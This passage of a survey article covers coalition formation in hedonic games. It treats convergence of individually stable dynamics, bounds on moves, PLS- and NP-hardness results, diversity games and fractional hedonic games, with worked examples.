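Nobody can leave this group, because it has fewer than s members and nobody in the cycle leaves a group that small. Suppose some player J joins it, bringing it back to s members. J left a group of some size t, so t is at least s. The move made J better off, so t cannot equal s. J therefore prefers s to a larger size t. With naturally single-peaked preferences, J's favourite size is then below t, and J likes no size above t better than t itself.

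From this point on, J's group always has fewer than s members or a size that J strictly prefers to t. Either way, it has fewer than t members. This is true when J joins, and each kind of move that affects J's group keeps it true:

- J moves to another group. Nobody leaves a group with fewer than s members, so J was in a group whose size J preferred to t. The new one is better still.
- Someone joins J's group. If J preferred its size to t before, J still does, because J would not consent to a loss. If the group had fewer than s members, it now has at most s, and J prefers s to t.
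- Someone leaves J's group. The group had at least s members, so J preferred its size to t. If it now has s − 1 members, it is smaller than s. Otherwise its new size is s or lies between s and its old size. J prefers both of those to t, and with single-peaked preferences, J also prefers everything between them to t.

J can therefore never be in a group of t members again. But J was in one before joining, and a cycle returns to every partition it passes through. So nobody can join the remaining group. It never changes, and the group that L left cannot form again, which contradicts the assumption that there is a cycle.

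The argument needs a small change if s is 1, because then nobody stays behind when L leaves. The number of groups falls by one, so at some point in the cycle somebody must raise it again by leaving a larger group to be alone. That player takes the place of J. They prefer size 1 to t, the size of the group they left, so they can never be in a group of t members again.

The seven-player cycle shows where the proof needs the natural order. The smallest group that anyone leaves in the cycle is player 1 alone, so s is 1. Player 2 later leaves a group of four to be alone. By the proof's argument, player 2 should then never be in a group of four or more again. But player 2 likes a group of five best, and returns to one two moves after leaving the pair with player 1. If player 2's preferences were naturally single-peaked, preferring 1 to 4 would rule out preferring 5 to 4.

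The proof also requires consent to newcomers, who could otherwise bring J's group back to t members against J's will, as A does to B in run-and-chase.

A limit on the number of groups doesn't affect convergence, because it only removes moves that would start a new group, and removing moves cannot create a cycle.

The 2021 version had a different proof that worked only for strict preferences, in which no player is indifferent between two sizes. The proof starts with a player moving to a larger group. The members who admit the newcomer must strictly gain, so their favourite sizes are at least as large as the new size. For the players to return to the starting partition, the group has to break up again. The first of the admitting members to leave must then move to a still larger group, whose members also strictly gain. Repeating the argument gives an endless series of larger groups, which is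 impossible with finitely many players. The 2021 paper left open whether convergence also holds with indifference. Brandt and colleagues settled this question with the smallest-group proof in their 2023 journal version, where they thank Abheek Ghosh for insights that helped to extend the result.

### How many moves it takes

The smallest-group argument shows that no partition recurs, so the number of partitions is an upper bound on the number of moves. For 15 players, that bound is 1,382,958,545. A better bound requires a quantity that changes steadily with each move, as a potential does.

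The number of pairs of players who share a group is the obvious candidate for a potential function, but it is not one. When a player leaves a group of a members and joins one that then has b members, they lose a − 1 companions and gain b − 1, so the number of pairs changes by b − a. It rises when the new group is larger and falls when it is smaller, and players with different favourite group sizes make both kinds of move. Still, moves to smaller groups cannot go on for long unless moves to larger groups keep raising the count. If Brandt and colleagues could limit the number of moves to larger groups, they would have a limit on the total number of moves.

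For this they use a second function, which depends on the history of moves as well as on the current partition. They attach a number to every player and every group, all 0 at the start, and update the numbers after each move:

- A player who moves to a larger group gets the size of the group they left. A player who moves to a smaller group keeps their old number.
- Each member of the receiving group gets the size that the group had before the newcomer arrived.
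- The receiving group gets the newcomer's number.
- The players left behind keep their numbers if the mover went to a smaller group, if the mover was the last to join, or if these players' numbers are all still 0. The number of their group becomes 0.
- Otherwise, the players left behind all get the new size of their group, whose own number becomes 0. The exception is when the last player to join is still there and has a number below the new size. Then that player and the group keep their numbers, and the others get one less than the new size.

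The function is the sum of all these numbers. Once a player's number is above 0, it is always a group size that is smaller than their favourite and that they like no more than their current group's size. It measures how far the player has already moved towards their favourite. When a player joins a group, its existing members get its old size as their number, because that size meets both conditions. With strict preferences, they consent only if they gain, so their favourite must be larger than the old size.

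A player whose favourite group size is 2 may go from being alone to being in a group of three, if they prefer three to one, and then the group is larger than they would like. It cannot be larger than the other members would like, because they gained when it grew. So in any group that someone has joined since the start, the group can be too large only for the last player to join. The function has to keep track of past moves because the current partition does not show who joined last.

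A game with four players shows how it works. W ranks the sizes 3, 2, 1, 4, and X ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4. Y and Z both rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. All four start alone:

| Partition | Next move | Pairs sharing a group | Sum of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W}, {X}, {Y}, {Z} | Y joins Z | 0 | 0 |
| {W}, {X}, {Y,Z} | X joins {Y,Z} | 1 | 3 |
| {W}, {X,Y,Z} | X joins W | 3 | 6 |
| {W,X}, {Y,Z} | W joins {Y,Z} | 2 | 7 |
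| {X}, {W,Y,Z} | none | 3 | 9 |

In the second move, X gets 1, the size of the group X left. Y and Z each get 2, the old size of their group, and the new group gets X's number, 1, for a total of 6. X then moves to a smaller group, which lowers the number of pairs from 3 to 2, but the sum still rises because W gains a companion and gets 1.

The players could also have reached the last partition in two moves. If W had joined Y and Z as soon as they were together, W would have got 1, Y and Z would have got 2 each, their group would have got 1, and X would have stayed at 0. The sum would then have been 6 instead of 9 for the same partition, whereas an ordinary potential has only one value for each partition.

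Brandt and colleagues prove that the sum rises by at least 1 whenever a player moves to a larger group and never falls when a player moves to a smaller one. The numbers belonging to a group and its members add up to at most the square of the group's size, so with n players the sum is at most n². Players can therefore make at most n² moves to larger groups.

The number of pairs then limits the moves to smaller groups. It starts at no more than n(n − 1)/2, and each move to a larger group raises it by at most n − 1. Each move to a smaller group lowers it by at least 1, and it is never negative. There can therefore be at most n(n − 1)/2 + n²(n − 1) moves to smaller groups, which is less than n³. The process ends within n² + n³ moves, whatever the starting partition and whoever moves. This bound is 1,100 moves for ten players and 3,600 for 15. For six players or fewer, the number of partitions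 gives a smaller bound.

Brandt and colleagues also use convergence in anonymous games to prove a result about groups that contain two types of people. Without natural single-peakedness, even deciding whether a given anonymous game can cycle is computationally hard.

### Indifference between sizes

The bound on the number of moves holds only for strict preferences. Suppose a player likes size 2 best, likes sizes 3 and 4 equally, and likes size 1 least. In a group of three, this player would accept a fourth member, although the group is already larger than their favourite size. With ties, a member's consent doesn't imply that their favourite size is larger than the old size. The newcomer's favourite may also be smaller than the new group, so the function would have to account for several such players at once, and its rules allow for only one.

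Moves still always end in this case, by the smallest-group argument. But in 2023 Brandt and colleagues listed as an open problem whether the number of moves stays within some fixed power of n. Two later papers on such processes do not answer it. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) also requires consent to join, but examines which preferences and network shapes guarantee convergence when players are connected by a network. Zech and Bullinger consider players who add up or average the values they give to individual members. The problem still appears to be open, and nobody has published an example in which indifference makes the process much slower.

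## The time to convergence and the difficulty of predicting it, from 2010

A potential function guarantees that the players will eventually stop moving, but not that they will stop soon. The limit of n² + n³ moves for single-peaked preferences needed a special construction, and in other games that always converge, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of players. When preferences allow cycles, it may be impractical to work out whether the moves will end, even for someone who knows every player's preferences.

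### Small values and large values

In the symmetric games of Bogomolnaia and Jackson, the potential P is the sum of the values of all pairs who share a group, and each move changes P by exactly the mover's gain. If the values are whole numbers, every improving move raises P by at least 1. With n players and every value between −W and W, P is the sum of at most n(n − 1)/2 values, so it stays between −Wn(n − 1)/2 and Wn(n − 1)/2, and the players can make at most Wn(n − 1) improving moves. For 41 players with values between −5 and 5, the limit is 8,200 moves.

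If the values have ten digits, they are still easy to write down, but the limit rises to trillions of moves. Players can use up a large number of moves, as a game with seven players, numbered 0 to 6, begins to show. Its values are:

- Players 1 and 2 each have the value −9 with player 0.
- Players 3 and 4 each have the value 3 with player 0, 3 with player 1 and −3 with player 2.
- Players 5 and 6 each have the value 1 with player 0, 1 with player 3 and −1 with player 4.
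- All other pairs have the value 0.

Players 3 and 4 want to be away from player 0 only while player 1 is away and player 2 is not. Players 5 and 6 respond to players 3 and 4 in the same way. If all seven start together, they can make these 14 moves:

| Next to move | Each mover's payoff | Player 0's group afterwards | Other group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 → 0 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
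| 3 | 2 → 3 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3 |
| 5, then 6 | 0 → 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 0 → 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 6, then 5 | 0 → 1 | 0, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | −9 → −6 | 0, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 0 → 1 | 0, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5, then 6 | 0 → 1 | 0, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 6, then 5 | 0 → 1 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |

Players 1 and 2 move once each, players 3 and 4 twice, and players 5 and 6 four times. Tripling all the existing values and giving two new players the values 1, 1 and −1 with players 0, 5 and 6 adds another pair, who can move eight times each. With m pairs, the sequence has 2^(m+1) − 2 moves. For 20 pairs (41 players), that is 2,097,150 moves, and the largest value is about 1.16 billion.

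The final partition is Nash stable, and the seven players could have reached it in two moves. If player 2 joins player 1 right after player 1 leaves, nobody else wants to move. A long sequence may therefore result only from a bad order of moves, which someone directing the players could avoid. Whether a director can always find a short way to a stable partition is a separate question.

### Finding a stable partition by any method

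*Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) combines two conference papers on this question, from 2010 and 2011. It treats the search for a stable partition as a local search, which starts from some solution and repeatedly replaces it with a better one that differs by a small change, until no small change improves it. Here the solutions are partitions, a small change is one player's move, and P measures how good a partition is.

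The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains local search problems in which each step is quick. A computer must be able to produce a starting solution, calculate a solution's value, and find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists, all in a time that grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class sets no limit on the number of steps.

A problem is PLS-complete if one can quickly translate every problem in PLS into it. A fast method for one PLS-complete problem, even one that ignored the individual steps, would therefore solve every problem in PLS quickly. Finding an equilibrium in Rosenthal's congestion games is PLS-complete too. Researchers believe that no fast method exists, partly because one would settle several long-standing open problems. But PLS problems are very unlikely to be as hard as the NP-hard problems discussed below.

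Gairing and Savani proved that finding a Nash stable partition in a symmetric game is PLS-complete. They began with party affiliation games, in which each player joins one of two parties and receives the sum of its values for the other members. Schäffer and Yannakakis had shown in 1991 that finding a stable division into two parties is PLS-complete. Hedonic games allow any number of groups, which can make the problem trivial. If all values are negative, leaving every player alone is stable, and if all are positive, putting everyone in one group is stable.

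Gairing and Savani add two special players to force the players into two groups. For example, three players who have the values −1, −2 and −3 with one another would all stay alone in an ordinary hedonic game. In the new game, each of them has the value 7 with both special players, and the special players have the value −22 with each other. The special players will separate, since the three others together are worth at most 21 to either of them. Each ordinary player will join one of the special players, because 7 outweighs all the dislikes combined. The two special players are equally attractive, so the choice between them depends only on the original values, and the two players with the value −1 end up together. In general, anyone who could find a Nash stable partition quickly could find a stable division into parties just as quickly.

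Finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete, even though every Nash stable partition is individually stable and there are usually others. Players can now stop someone they dislike from joining their group, so the proof has to keep these vetoes from blocking the moves it relies on. It starts from party affiliation games in which each player dislikes at most one other, and replaces each dislike with extra players who reproduce its effect on the two players' choices. The 2011 version missed a special case, which the full version handles. The construction uses five groups. There is a fast method when only two groups can form, and Gairing and Savani left the cases of three and four groups open.

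The difficulty depends on whose consent a move needs:

| To join a group | To leave a group | Finding a stable partition |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's consent | nobody's consent | PLS-complete (Nash stability) |
| every member's consent | nobody's consent | PLS-complete (individual stability) |
| a fixed share of the votes | nobody's consent | PLS-complete |
| members' values for the player add up to 0 or more | members' values for the player add up to 0 or less | PLS-complete |
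| nobody's consent | every member's consent | at most 2n moves |
| every member's consent | every member's consent | at most n moves if everyone starts alone |
| at least half of the votes | more than half of the votes | at most twice as many moves as there are pairs with a value other than 0 |
| nobody's consent | a fixed share of the votes, short of all | unknown |

Requiring consent to leave makes the problem easier because liking is mutual. Once a player joins someone who likes them, each can veto the other's departure, so neither moves again. If players never join a group in which nobody likes them, each moves at most twice, once to be alone and once to join a group, so n players make at most 2n moves.

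The rule with two majorities uses a different potential, the number of pairs in the same group who like each other minus the number who dislike each other. A player moves from a group where most of those who care about them dislike them to one where at least half of those who care like them, so each move raises the potential by at least 1. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs, so the potential stays between -4,950 and 4,950 and the players can make at most 9,900 moves, even if the values have a thousand digits.

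*Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) studies games in which the members of a group must be connected through a network. It shows that finding a Nash stable partition is PLS-complete even on a star, where every link runs through one central player and only that player's group can have more than one member.

### Can the moves end, and must they?

In symmetric games, the players always stop somewhere, and the difficulty lies in finding out where. In games with cycles, one can ask two questions about a given game and starting partition:

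- Can some sequence of moves reach a stable partition?
- Must every sequence reach one?

Zech and Bullinger call these possible and necessary convergence.

Brandt and colleagues studied both questions for moves that need the receiving group's consent. They proved that the first is NP-hard and the second co-NP-hard in several classes of games. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find, and nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. For co-NP-hard problems, the answer is yes when no solution exists.

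These classes include games in which players simply approve or disapprove of each group, and anonymous games, even if no player is indifferent between two group sizes. With naturally single-peaked preferences, however, the answer to both questions is always yes.

In a fractional hedonic game, a player values a group by adding up the values she gives its other members and dividing by the group's size. If no value is negative, a stable partition always exists, because putting everyone in one group is Nash stable: a player could only leave to be alone and get 0. But even if the values are also symmetric, it is NP-hard to tell whether players who start alone can reach any individually stable partition.

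### Building a small game into a larger one

The proofs of these results turn a puzzle into a game. In the puzzle Zech and Bullinger use, the solver chooses from a collection of three-element sets so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. If the sets are {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {d, e, f}, the first and third are a solution. With 30 elements and 30 sets, there are about 30 million ways to choose the ten sets needed. With 90 elements and 90 sets, there are more than 10^23 ways to choose the 30 sets needed.

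The game has one player for each element, one for each set, and as many hosts as a solution has sets. Three more players link the puzzle to a small game. Call them the star, the fan and the companion. At the start, the set players are in the star's group, while the fan is with the companion. The fan wants to join the star but dislikes the set players. The game then works as follows:

1. Element players join hosts in any combination.
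2. A set player leaves the star for a host only if the host's group consists of exactly the three elements in that set. Nobody joins or leaves that group afterwards.
3. The fan joins the star once enough set players have left, which can happen only if their sets solve the puzzle.
4. The companion, now alone, can take part in the small game.

The question of whether every sequence must end requires a small game that can cycle with the companion but always ends without them. Run-and-chase works if players can join a coalition without consent. The chaser, A, is the companion. While the fan stays, A stays too, and B has nobody to run from. If the fan leaves, A starts to chase B and the two never stop. Every sequence of moves therefore ends if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for predicting convergence would also solve the puzzle quickly.

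The other question, whether some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition, needs a small game whose players cannot stop moving on their own. Run-and-chase works here too, with two copies of the puzzle, one for each of the groups {A} and {B}. If the puzzle has no solution, both companions stay where they are and A chases B forever. If it has a solution, some order of moves frees both companions, who join A and B. The chase then ends in a stable partition.

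Brandt and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a symmetric fractional game has an individually stable partition. They took an earlier proof for games without symmetry and replaced its small game with a symmetric one that has no such partition.

### One counterexample is enough

Earlier authors had built a separate proof around each small game. In 2025, Zech and Bullinger proved a general theorem that if a class contains a game without a stable partition, deciding possible convergence is NP-hard and deciding necessary convergence is co-NP-hard for that class. The theorem covers additively separable, fractional and modified fractional games. In modified fractional games, players divide the sum of the values by the number of other members instead of the size of the group.

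Five players in a ring who each prefer the next neighbour to the previous one form an additively separable game with no individually stable partition. By the theorem, this one example implies that both questions are hard for individual stability in such games.

The stability notion must meet two conditions. First, whether a move is allowed must depend only on how it changes the payoffs of the mover and the members of the two groups. Second, roughly speaking, if a move is allowed, any move that is at least as good for those involved must also be allowed. Most notions based on moves by one player meet both conditions, though some that depend on the payoff of the worst-off player do not. The theorem also needs a counterexample, and a notion that meets both conditions may not have one. For instance, if players may move only when doing so raises the total payoff, every sequence of moves ends.

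Zech and Bullinger found suitable small games for every voting rule except the one that requires unanimity in both groups, which defines contractual individual stability (CIS). In one of their games, seven of the nine players stand in a circle, numbered 1 to 7. Each of them values the two players before them at 1 each, the player three places before them at −3, and the others in the circle at 0. All seven value the remaining two players, G and H, at 1 each, and G and H are indifferent to everything.

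Suppose the groups are {G, 2, 3, 4} and {H, 1, 5, 6, 7}. Player 1 likes 6, 7 and H but dislikes 5, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. Player 1 would get 1 in G's group. Nobody in H's group objects to player 1 leaving. In G's group, 2 and 3 are in favour and 4 is against, so player 1 can join if two thirds of the votes are enough. Player 4 then gets 0 and would get 1 in H's group, where 5 and 6 are in favour and 7 is against. Player 4 moves, which makes player 7 want to leave, and so on round the circle. After seven moves, everyone in the circle has moved once and the groups are the same as at the start, except that G and H have changed places. After 14 moves, the partition is the same as at the start. Only one player wants to move at each step, so the players cannot avoid the cycle.

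If joining requires more votes, a larger circle has the same effect. For 99% approval, the construction uses a circle of 201 players. Cycles therefore remain possible however close the entry requirement is to unanimity, even if leaving needs everyone's consent.

These worst-case results do not imply that a typical game is hard to predict, and with only a few players a computer can check every partition. They also do not rule out that narrower classes of preferences are easier, as symmetric and single-peaked preferences are.

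### When both groups must agree

Under CIS, both questions have the same easy answer, because every move raises the total payoff and the process always ends. In symmetric games, it ends after at most n moves if all players start alone. Without symmetry, the number of moves depends on their order.

Zech and Bullinger prove that in additively separable games, if players who start alone can reach a stable partition, they can reach it in exactly n − k moves, where n is the number of players and k is the number of groups in the partition. For 100 players who end up in 20 groups, that is 80 moves. The proof shortens any sequence of moves that ends in this partition. Each final group has exactly one member who never moved. Every other player skips all but their last move and goes directly from being alone to that member's group, in the order of the last moves in the original sequence.

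The shortened moves are still improving, and nobody objects to them. Some members of the group a player joined in the original sequence may not have arrived yet, so the player now joins a subset of that group. The player cannot like any missing member, because that member later left a group containing the player, who would have vetoed the departure of someone they liked. The player is therefore at least as well off in the smaller group. Its members cannot object either, since they would have objected in the original sequence too.

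For example, suppose player 1 values player 2 at 1 and player 3 at 2, while players 2 and 3 are indifferent to everyone. Player 1 could join player 2 first and then, with player 2's consent, move to player 3. In the shortened sequence, player 1 joins player 3 directly.

However, this method needs the original sequence, which may be extremely long. Zech and Bullinger construct games with k(k + 1)/2 + k + 1 players in which players who start alone can make at least 2^(k−1) moves. For k = 20, the game has 231 players and allows more than half a million moves, although 230 or fewer would be enough.

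In these games, k + 1 players stay where they are and mark the available groups. The others belong to levels 1 to k, with i players at level i. Nobody dislikes anyone, so nobody objects to a newcomer. Players value the markers slightly, players at higher levels enormously, and anyone at their own level or below not at all. A player can therefore leave a group only if it contains nobody from a lower level. Zech and Bullinger compare the process to counting in binary. The lower levels first gather in one group, which frees the players at the next level to spread out. That makes other groups much more attractive to the lower levels, which then repeat their whole sequence of moves. Each level thus doubles the number of moves, as each pair does in the symmetric example. The values again have to be huge, and for k = 20 the largest has 521 digits.

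Such long sequences depend on players who like someone who is indifferent to them. If there are s such players, one can quickly find a sequence of at most s^s + n moves. The other players move first, at most once each, and then stay put. Each of the s players next joins the best group that contains one of the others, if possible, and then the s players make whatever moves remain. For 100 players and s = 4, the limit is 356 moves.

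It is still unknown whether a fast method can find, for every additively separable game, a CIS partition in which nobody is worse off than alone. An older method finds some CIS partition quickly, but it may leave some players worse off than alone. Starting with every player alone avoids this. From other starting partitions, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the players can reach a CIS partition in which nobody is worse off than alone. This is true even if every value is 1 or −1.

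### Moves by whole groups

The players have so far moved one at a time, but several may also leave their groups together to form a new one. *Non-convergence to stability in coalition formation games* (Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme, 2020) assumes that every member of the new group must gain and that the players they leave behind end up alone. A partition is stable in this model if no set of players can make such a move. The paper proves that partitions can cycle exactly when the preferences contain a ring, which is a circular list of at least three groups, each with two or more members, in which everyone who belongs to two consecutive groups prefers the later one. One can therefore detect cycles from the preferences without following the moves.

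In an example from Bogomolnaia and Jackson, each of three players ranks one pair first, the group of three second, the other pair third and being alone last. Player 1 prefers {1,2} to {1,3}, player 2 prefers {2,3} to {1,2}, and player 3 prefers {1,3} to {2,3}. The group of three is the only stable outcome, but players who start with a pair and a single player never reach it, because one member of the pair is always in their favourite group and refuses to leave it for the group of three. The other member leaves to form a new pair with the single player, so the players cycle from {1,2} to {2,3} to {1,3} and back to {1,2}.

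A ring does not always prevent convergence. If all three players liked the group of three best, they could still go round the ring of pairs, but from any pair they could also form the group of three, which nobody would leave.

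## Preferences over group composition and average liking, from 2019

Members of a group may care more about the kinds of people in it than about its size. Boehmer and Elkind (2019), in *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games*, give the example of French exchange students forming study groups in a class at a Spanish university. Some want to practise their Spanish and avoid compatriots, while others feel safer with a few French speakers. Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi had introduced hedonic diversity games shortly before. In these games, players are of two types, red and blue, and each cares only about the share of reds in their own group. A group of two reds and one blue is therefore as good as a group of four reds and two blues. For a red player, being alone is as good as being with ten other reds, because the share is 1 either way.

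If anyone can join any group, one red and one blue player can prevent stability through run-and-chase. From here on, joining a group therefore requires its members' consent unless stated otherwise.

### A stable partition always exists

Bredereck and colleagues proved that an individually stable partition exists if preferences are single-peaked. Boehmer and Elkind proved that one exists whatever the preferences, with a simpler method that builds one large group:

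1. Find the players who like a half-red group at least as much as a group of only their own type. Put as many of them as possible into one group with equal numbers of reds and blues, and leave everyone else alone.
2. Let the players who are alone join this group one at a time, whenever they gain and no member objects, until nobody else can.

Suppose the reds run out first in step 1. Every red left outside would rather be alone than in a half-red group, so none will pair with a blue. Outsiders of the same type have no reason to join each other, since their share would not change. A member who leaves the large group can only be alone, join an outsider of the same type or form a mixed pair. The original members like none of these better than staying, because they have agreed to every change since the group was half red. A red who joined later likes a mixed pair even less than being alone, and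 a blue who joined later would find no red outsider willing to form one.

The result may still be poor. Suppose four blues and one red all prefer being together to any other grouping, but the blues would rather be alone than in a mixed pair. Step 1 then selects nobody, and all five stay alone.

### Simulations and a 26-player cycle

Boehmer and Elkind also simulated players moving between groups. They generated games with 4 to 100 players, half of them red, and drew single-peaked preferences in three ways. They started each run from a random partition and chose each move at random from those allowed. Every run ended, and the number of moves grew no faster than the square of the number of players. They asked whether such moves always end.

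In 2021 Brandt and colleagues showed that they do not. Their counterexample has 12 reds and 14 blues, with strict and naturally single-peaked preferences, which here means single-peaked when the shares run from 0 to 1. Only four players move, and they rank the shares they meet as follows:

| Player | Red shares, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| R1 (red) | 4/7, 1/4, 1/7, 2/3 |
| R2 (red) | 1/4, 3/8, 3/7, 1/7 |
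| B1 (blue) | 3/8, 5/7, 5/6, 2/7 |
| B2 (blue) | 5/7, 4/7, 1/2, 5/6 |

The other 22 players stay in four groups. Group 1 has two reds and four blues, group 2 has five reds, group 3 has three reds and two blues, and group 4 has six blues. The table shows which of the four movers are in each group:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Next move | Mover's red share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, R2 | | B2 | R1 | R2 to group 4 | 3/8 → 1/4 |
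| B1 | | B2 | R1, R2 | R1 to group 3 | 1/4 → 4/7 |
| B1 | | B2, R1 | R2 | B1 to group 2 | 2/7 → 5/6 |
| | B1 | B2, R1 | R2 | R2 to group 1 | 1/7 → 3/7 |
| R2 | B1 | B2, R1 | | B2 to group 2 | 4/7 → 5/7 |
| R2 | B1, B2 | R1 | | R1 to group 4 | 2/3 → 1/7 |
| R2 | B1, B2 | | R1 | B1 to group 1 | 5/7 → 3/8 |
| B1, R2 | B2 | | R1 | B2 to group 3 | 5/6 → 1/2 |

After the eighth move, the players are back in the arrangement shown in the first row. Newcomers harm nobody, because they need consent, but departures harm the players left behind. When R1 leaves group 4 in the second row, R2 drops from their favourite share, 1/4, to the worst of the four, 1/7. Each player who moves suffers such a drop once per cycle.

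The players can escape the cycle if R1 moves straight to group 3 in the first row, which gives R1 their favourite share and ends the process. Simulated players who move at random would eventually make this move, so a cycle like this one is compatible with the simulation results.

In some diversity games, players can get stuck in a cycle even though an individually stable partition exists. In one example with ten players, R is red, B is blue, and the other eight stay in three groups: two reds, two blues, and a middle group of one red and three blues. R would most like to be with B among the reds, and B would most like to be with R among the blues. R joins B among the reds, B leaves for the middle group, and R leaves for the blues. B then joins R there, R leaves for the middle group, and B returns to the reds, which restarts the cycle. At each step, this is the only move that any player both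 wants and is permitted to make.

Brandt and colleagues give one version of this game with strict preferences and another with naturally single-peaked preferences, but none with both. They leave open whether players can get stuck in a cycle when their preferences have both properties.

### Four conditions for convergence

In the 2021 paper, Brandt and colleagues also stated that moves always end if everyone starts alone and preferences are strict and single-peaked. In the full version of 2022, they corrected this and added a fourth condition. Every sequence of moves ends if all of the following hold:

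- No player is indifferent between two different shares.
- Preferences are naturally single-peaked.
- Everyone starts alone.
- No player joins a group that consists entirely of their own type.

The last condition, which Brandt and colleagues call solitary homogeneity, restricts players' moves only slightly. A player who would gain by joining a group of their own type would gain just as much by being alone, so the rule never blocks a player completely. Because players could follow the rule voluntarily, some sequence of moves starting with everyone alone reaches stability whenever preferences are strict and single-peaked.

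Dropping any one of the four conditions allows a cycle. Without single-peakedness, a cycle can occur with 12 players, and if players can be indifferent, it can occur with 10. The 26-player game has a cycle when players do not start alone.

For the remaining case, Brandt and colleagues show how players who start alone can reach the 26-player cycle if they may join groups of their own type. Groups such as the five reds are hard to assemble, because a red who is alone gains nothing by joining another red. But a player who has been in a mixed group may gain by joining their own type. Suppose a blue joins a mixed pair, which makes the red share 1/3, and the blue who was already there then leaves, which raises it to 1/2. If the remaining blue prefers a share of 0 to 1/2, they can move to a group of blues.

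Assembling group 3 is even harder. Seven blues first form a group and admit the three reds. The blues then leave one by one, each for a separate group of eight blues and four reds. Finally, the two blues who belong in group 3 join. The extra players bring the total to well over 100.

### Turning shares into sizes

The convergence proof turns the diversity game into a game about group size. It begins by showing that every group that forms has at most one red or at most one blue. Suppose a red player is with three blues. The red admitted the third blue, which lowered the share of reds from 1/3 to 1/4, and so must prefer 1/4 to 1/3. A second red would raise the share to 2/5, which is even further from 1/4 than 1/3 is, so the first red refuses. The rule on single-type groups prevents two reds from getting together first and admitting blues later.

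The share of reds is 1 divided by the group's size in a group with exactly one red, and 1 minus 1 divided by the size in a group with exactly one blue. For these groups, comparing shares on the same side of one half is therefore the same as comparing sizes, and single-peaked preferences over shares become single-peaked preferences over sizes.

The same correspondence explains the 12-player cycle. Two blue players move between three groups that each contain one red player, and their six moves follow the pattern of the seven-player cycle in which players care only about group size.

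For a red player who likes mostly red groups, being alone, where the share of reds is 1, comes next in order after the largest group with one blue. In a size game, however, a player who is alone is in the smallest group. Brandt and colleagues therefore give such players dummy companions, so that being alone counts as being in a large group.

The other complication is that some players spend time in groups whose share is on the opposite side of 1/2 from their favourite share, such as a red with a favourite share below 1/2 in a group of one blue and several reds. Brandt and colleagues construct a modified sequence in which these players stay alone instead, and bound how many moves this can leave out.

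The modified sequence consists of moves in a size game with strict, naturally single-peaked preferences, so it must end. Because of the dummy companions, it does not begin with everyone alone, so the proof needs the group-size result to hold for every starting partition. With n players, the number of moves in the original game grows at most in proportion to n⁵.

With three types, a stable partition is no longer guaranteed to exist. In an example from Boehmer and Elkind, one red, one blue and one green player have the same cyclic preferences over pairs as Bogomolnaia and Jackson's three players, but each would rather be alone than in the group of three, so no partition is stable.

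Even if players care only about the share of their own type in their group, there may be no stable partition when there are enough types. If each player is the only one of their type, that share is 1 divided by the group's size. These games therefore include every game in which players care only about group size, including the 15-player game with no individually stable partition.

### Why averages break the potential

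Symmetric values guarantee a potential function when each player adds up their values for the other members of their group. This guarantee fails in a fractional hedonic game, where players divide that sum by the size of the group, including themselves, because a newcomer also increases the number that existing members divide by.

Monderer and Shapley's four-move test shows with three players that averaging can rule out an exact potential. Player 3 stays at one of two sites, and players 1 and 2 start at the other. Players 1 and 3 value each other at 1, and player 2 and the others are neutral towards each other. Player 1 moves to player 3's site and gains 1/2, then player 2 follows and gains nothing. Player 1 moves back and loses only 1/3, because player 2's arrival lowered the average. Player 2 then returns with no gain or loss. The gains sum to 1/6 instead of zero, so the game has no exact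 potential. If player 1 added values instead of averaging them, the gain and the loss would both be 1.

Moves can also cycle. Brandt and colleagues found a symmetric game with 15 players and no individually stable partition, which settled a question open since 2015. They used a computer to find the values. The players form five trios in a ring, with members a, b and c. Players like the members of their own trio and of the two neighbouring trios, and dislike everyone else so strongly that one such player outweighs all the others. Suppose trios 5 and 1 are together and the other trios are separate. The members of trio 1 then move to trio 2:

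| Mover | Sum and average before | Sum and average after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,338 / 6 = 223 | 912 / 4 = 228 |
| b | 798 / 5 = 159.6 | 858 / 5 = 171.6 |
| c | 672 / 4 = 168 | 1,038 / 6 = 173 |

Nobody in the receiving group loses from any of these moves. Trios 1 and 2 are now together, and the members of trio 2 can move on to trio 3 in the same way. After 15 moves, every player has moved once and the original partition is back. If players added values instead of averaging them, player a would not make the first move, because that move lowers a's sum from 1,338 to 912.

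### Friends and admirers

The games become more predictable if every value is either 0 or 1. Suppose liking is mutual, so that any two players are either friends or strangers, and everyone starts alone. Nobody who has a friend in their group will admit a stranger, since that would lower their average. Groups therefore consist entirely of friends, and a member of a group of k players gets (k − 1)/k. Players gain only if a move puts them in a larger group, so each move increases the number of pairs of friends who share a group. With n players there are at most n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so there are at most that many moves.

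The process can still take many more moves than necessary. Suppose 55 players are all friends and first form ten groups of sizes 1 to 10, which takes 45 moves. The members of the smallest group then pass through all the larger groups in turn, followed by the members of the next smallest, and so on. This takes another 165 moves, although 54 moves would have been enough to bring everyone together. In general, someone directing the players could form the largest possible group of mutual friends, set it aside and repeat, so that nobody moves more than once, though finding the largest such group is a hard problem.

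The argument depends on the starting partition, because a group that starts with strangers in it need not follow this pattern. Brandt and colleagues left open whether moves always end from other starting partitions, and called this the most intriguing remaining case for guaranteed convergence.

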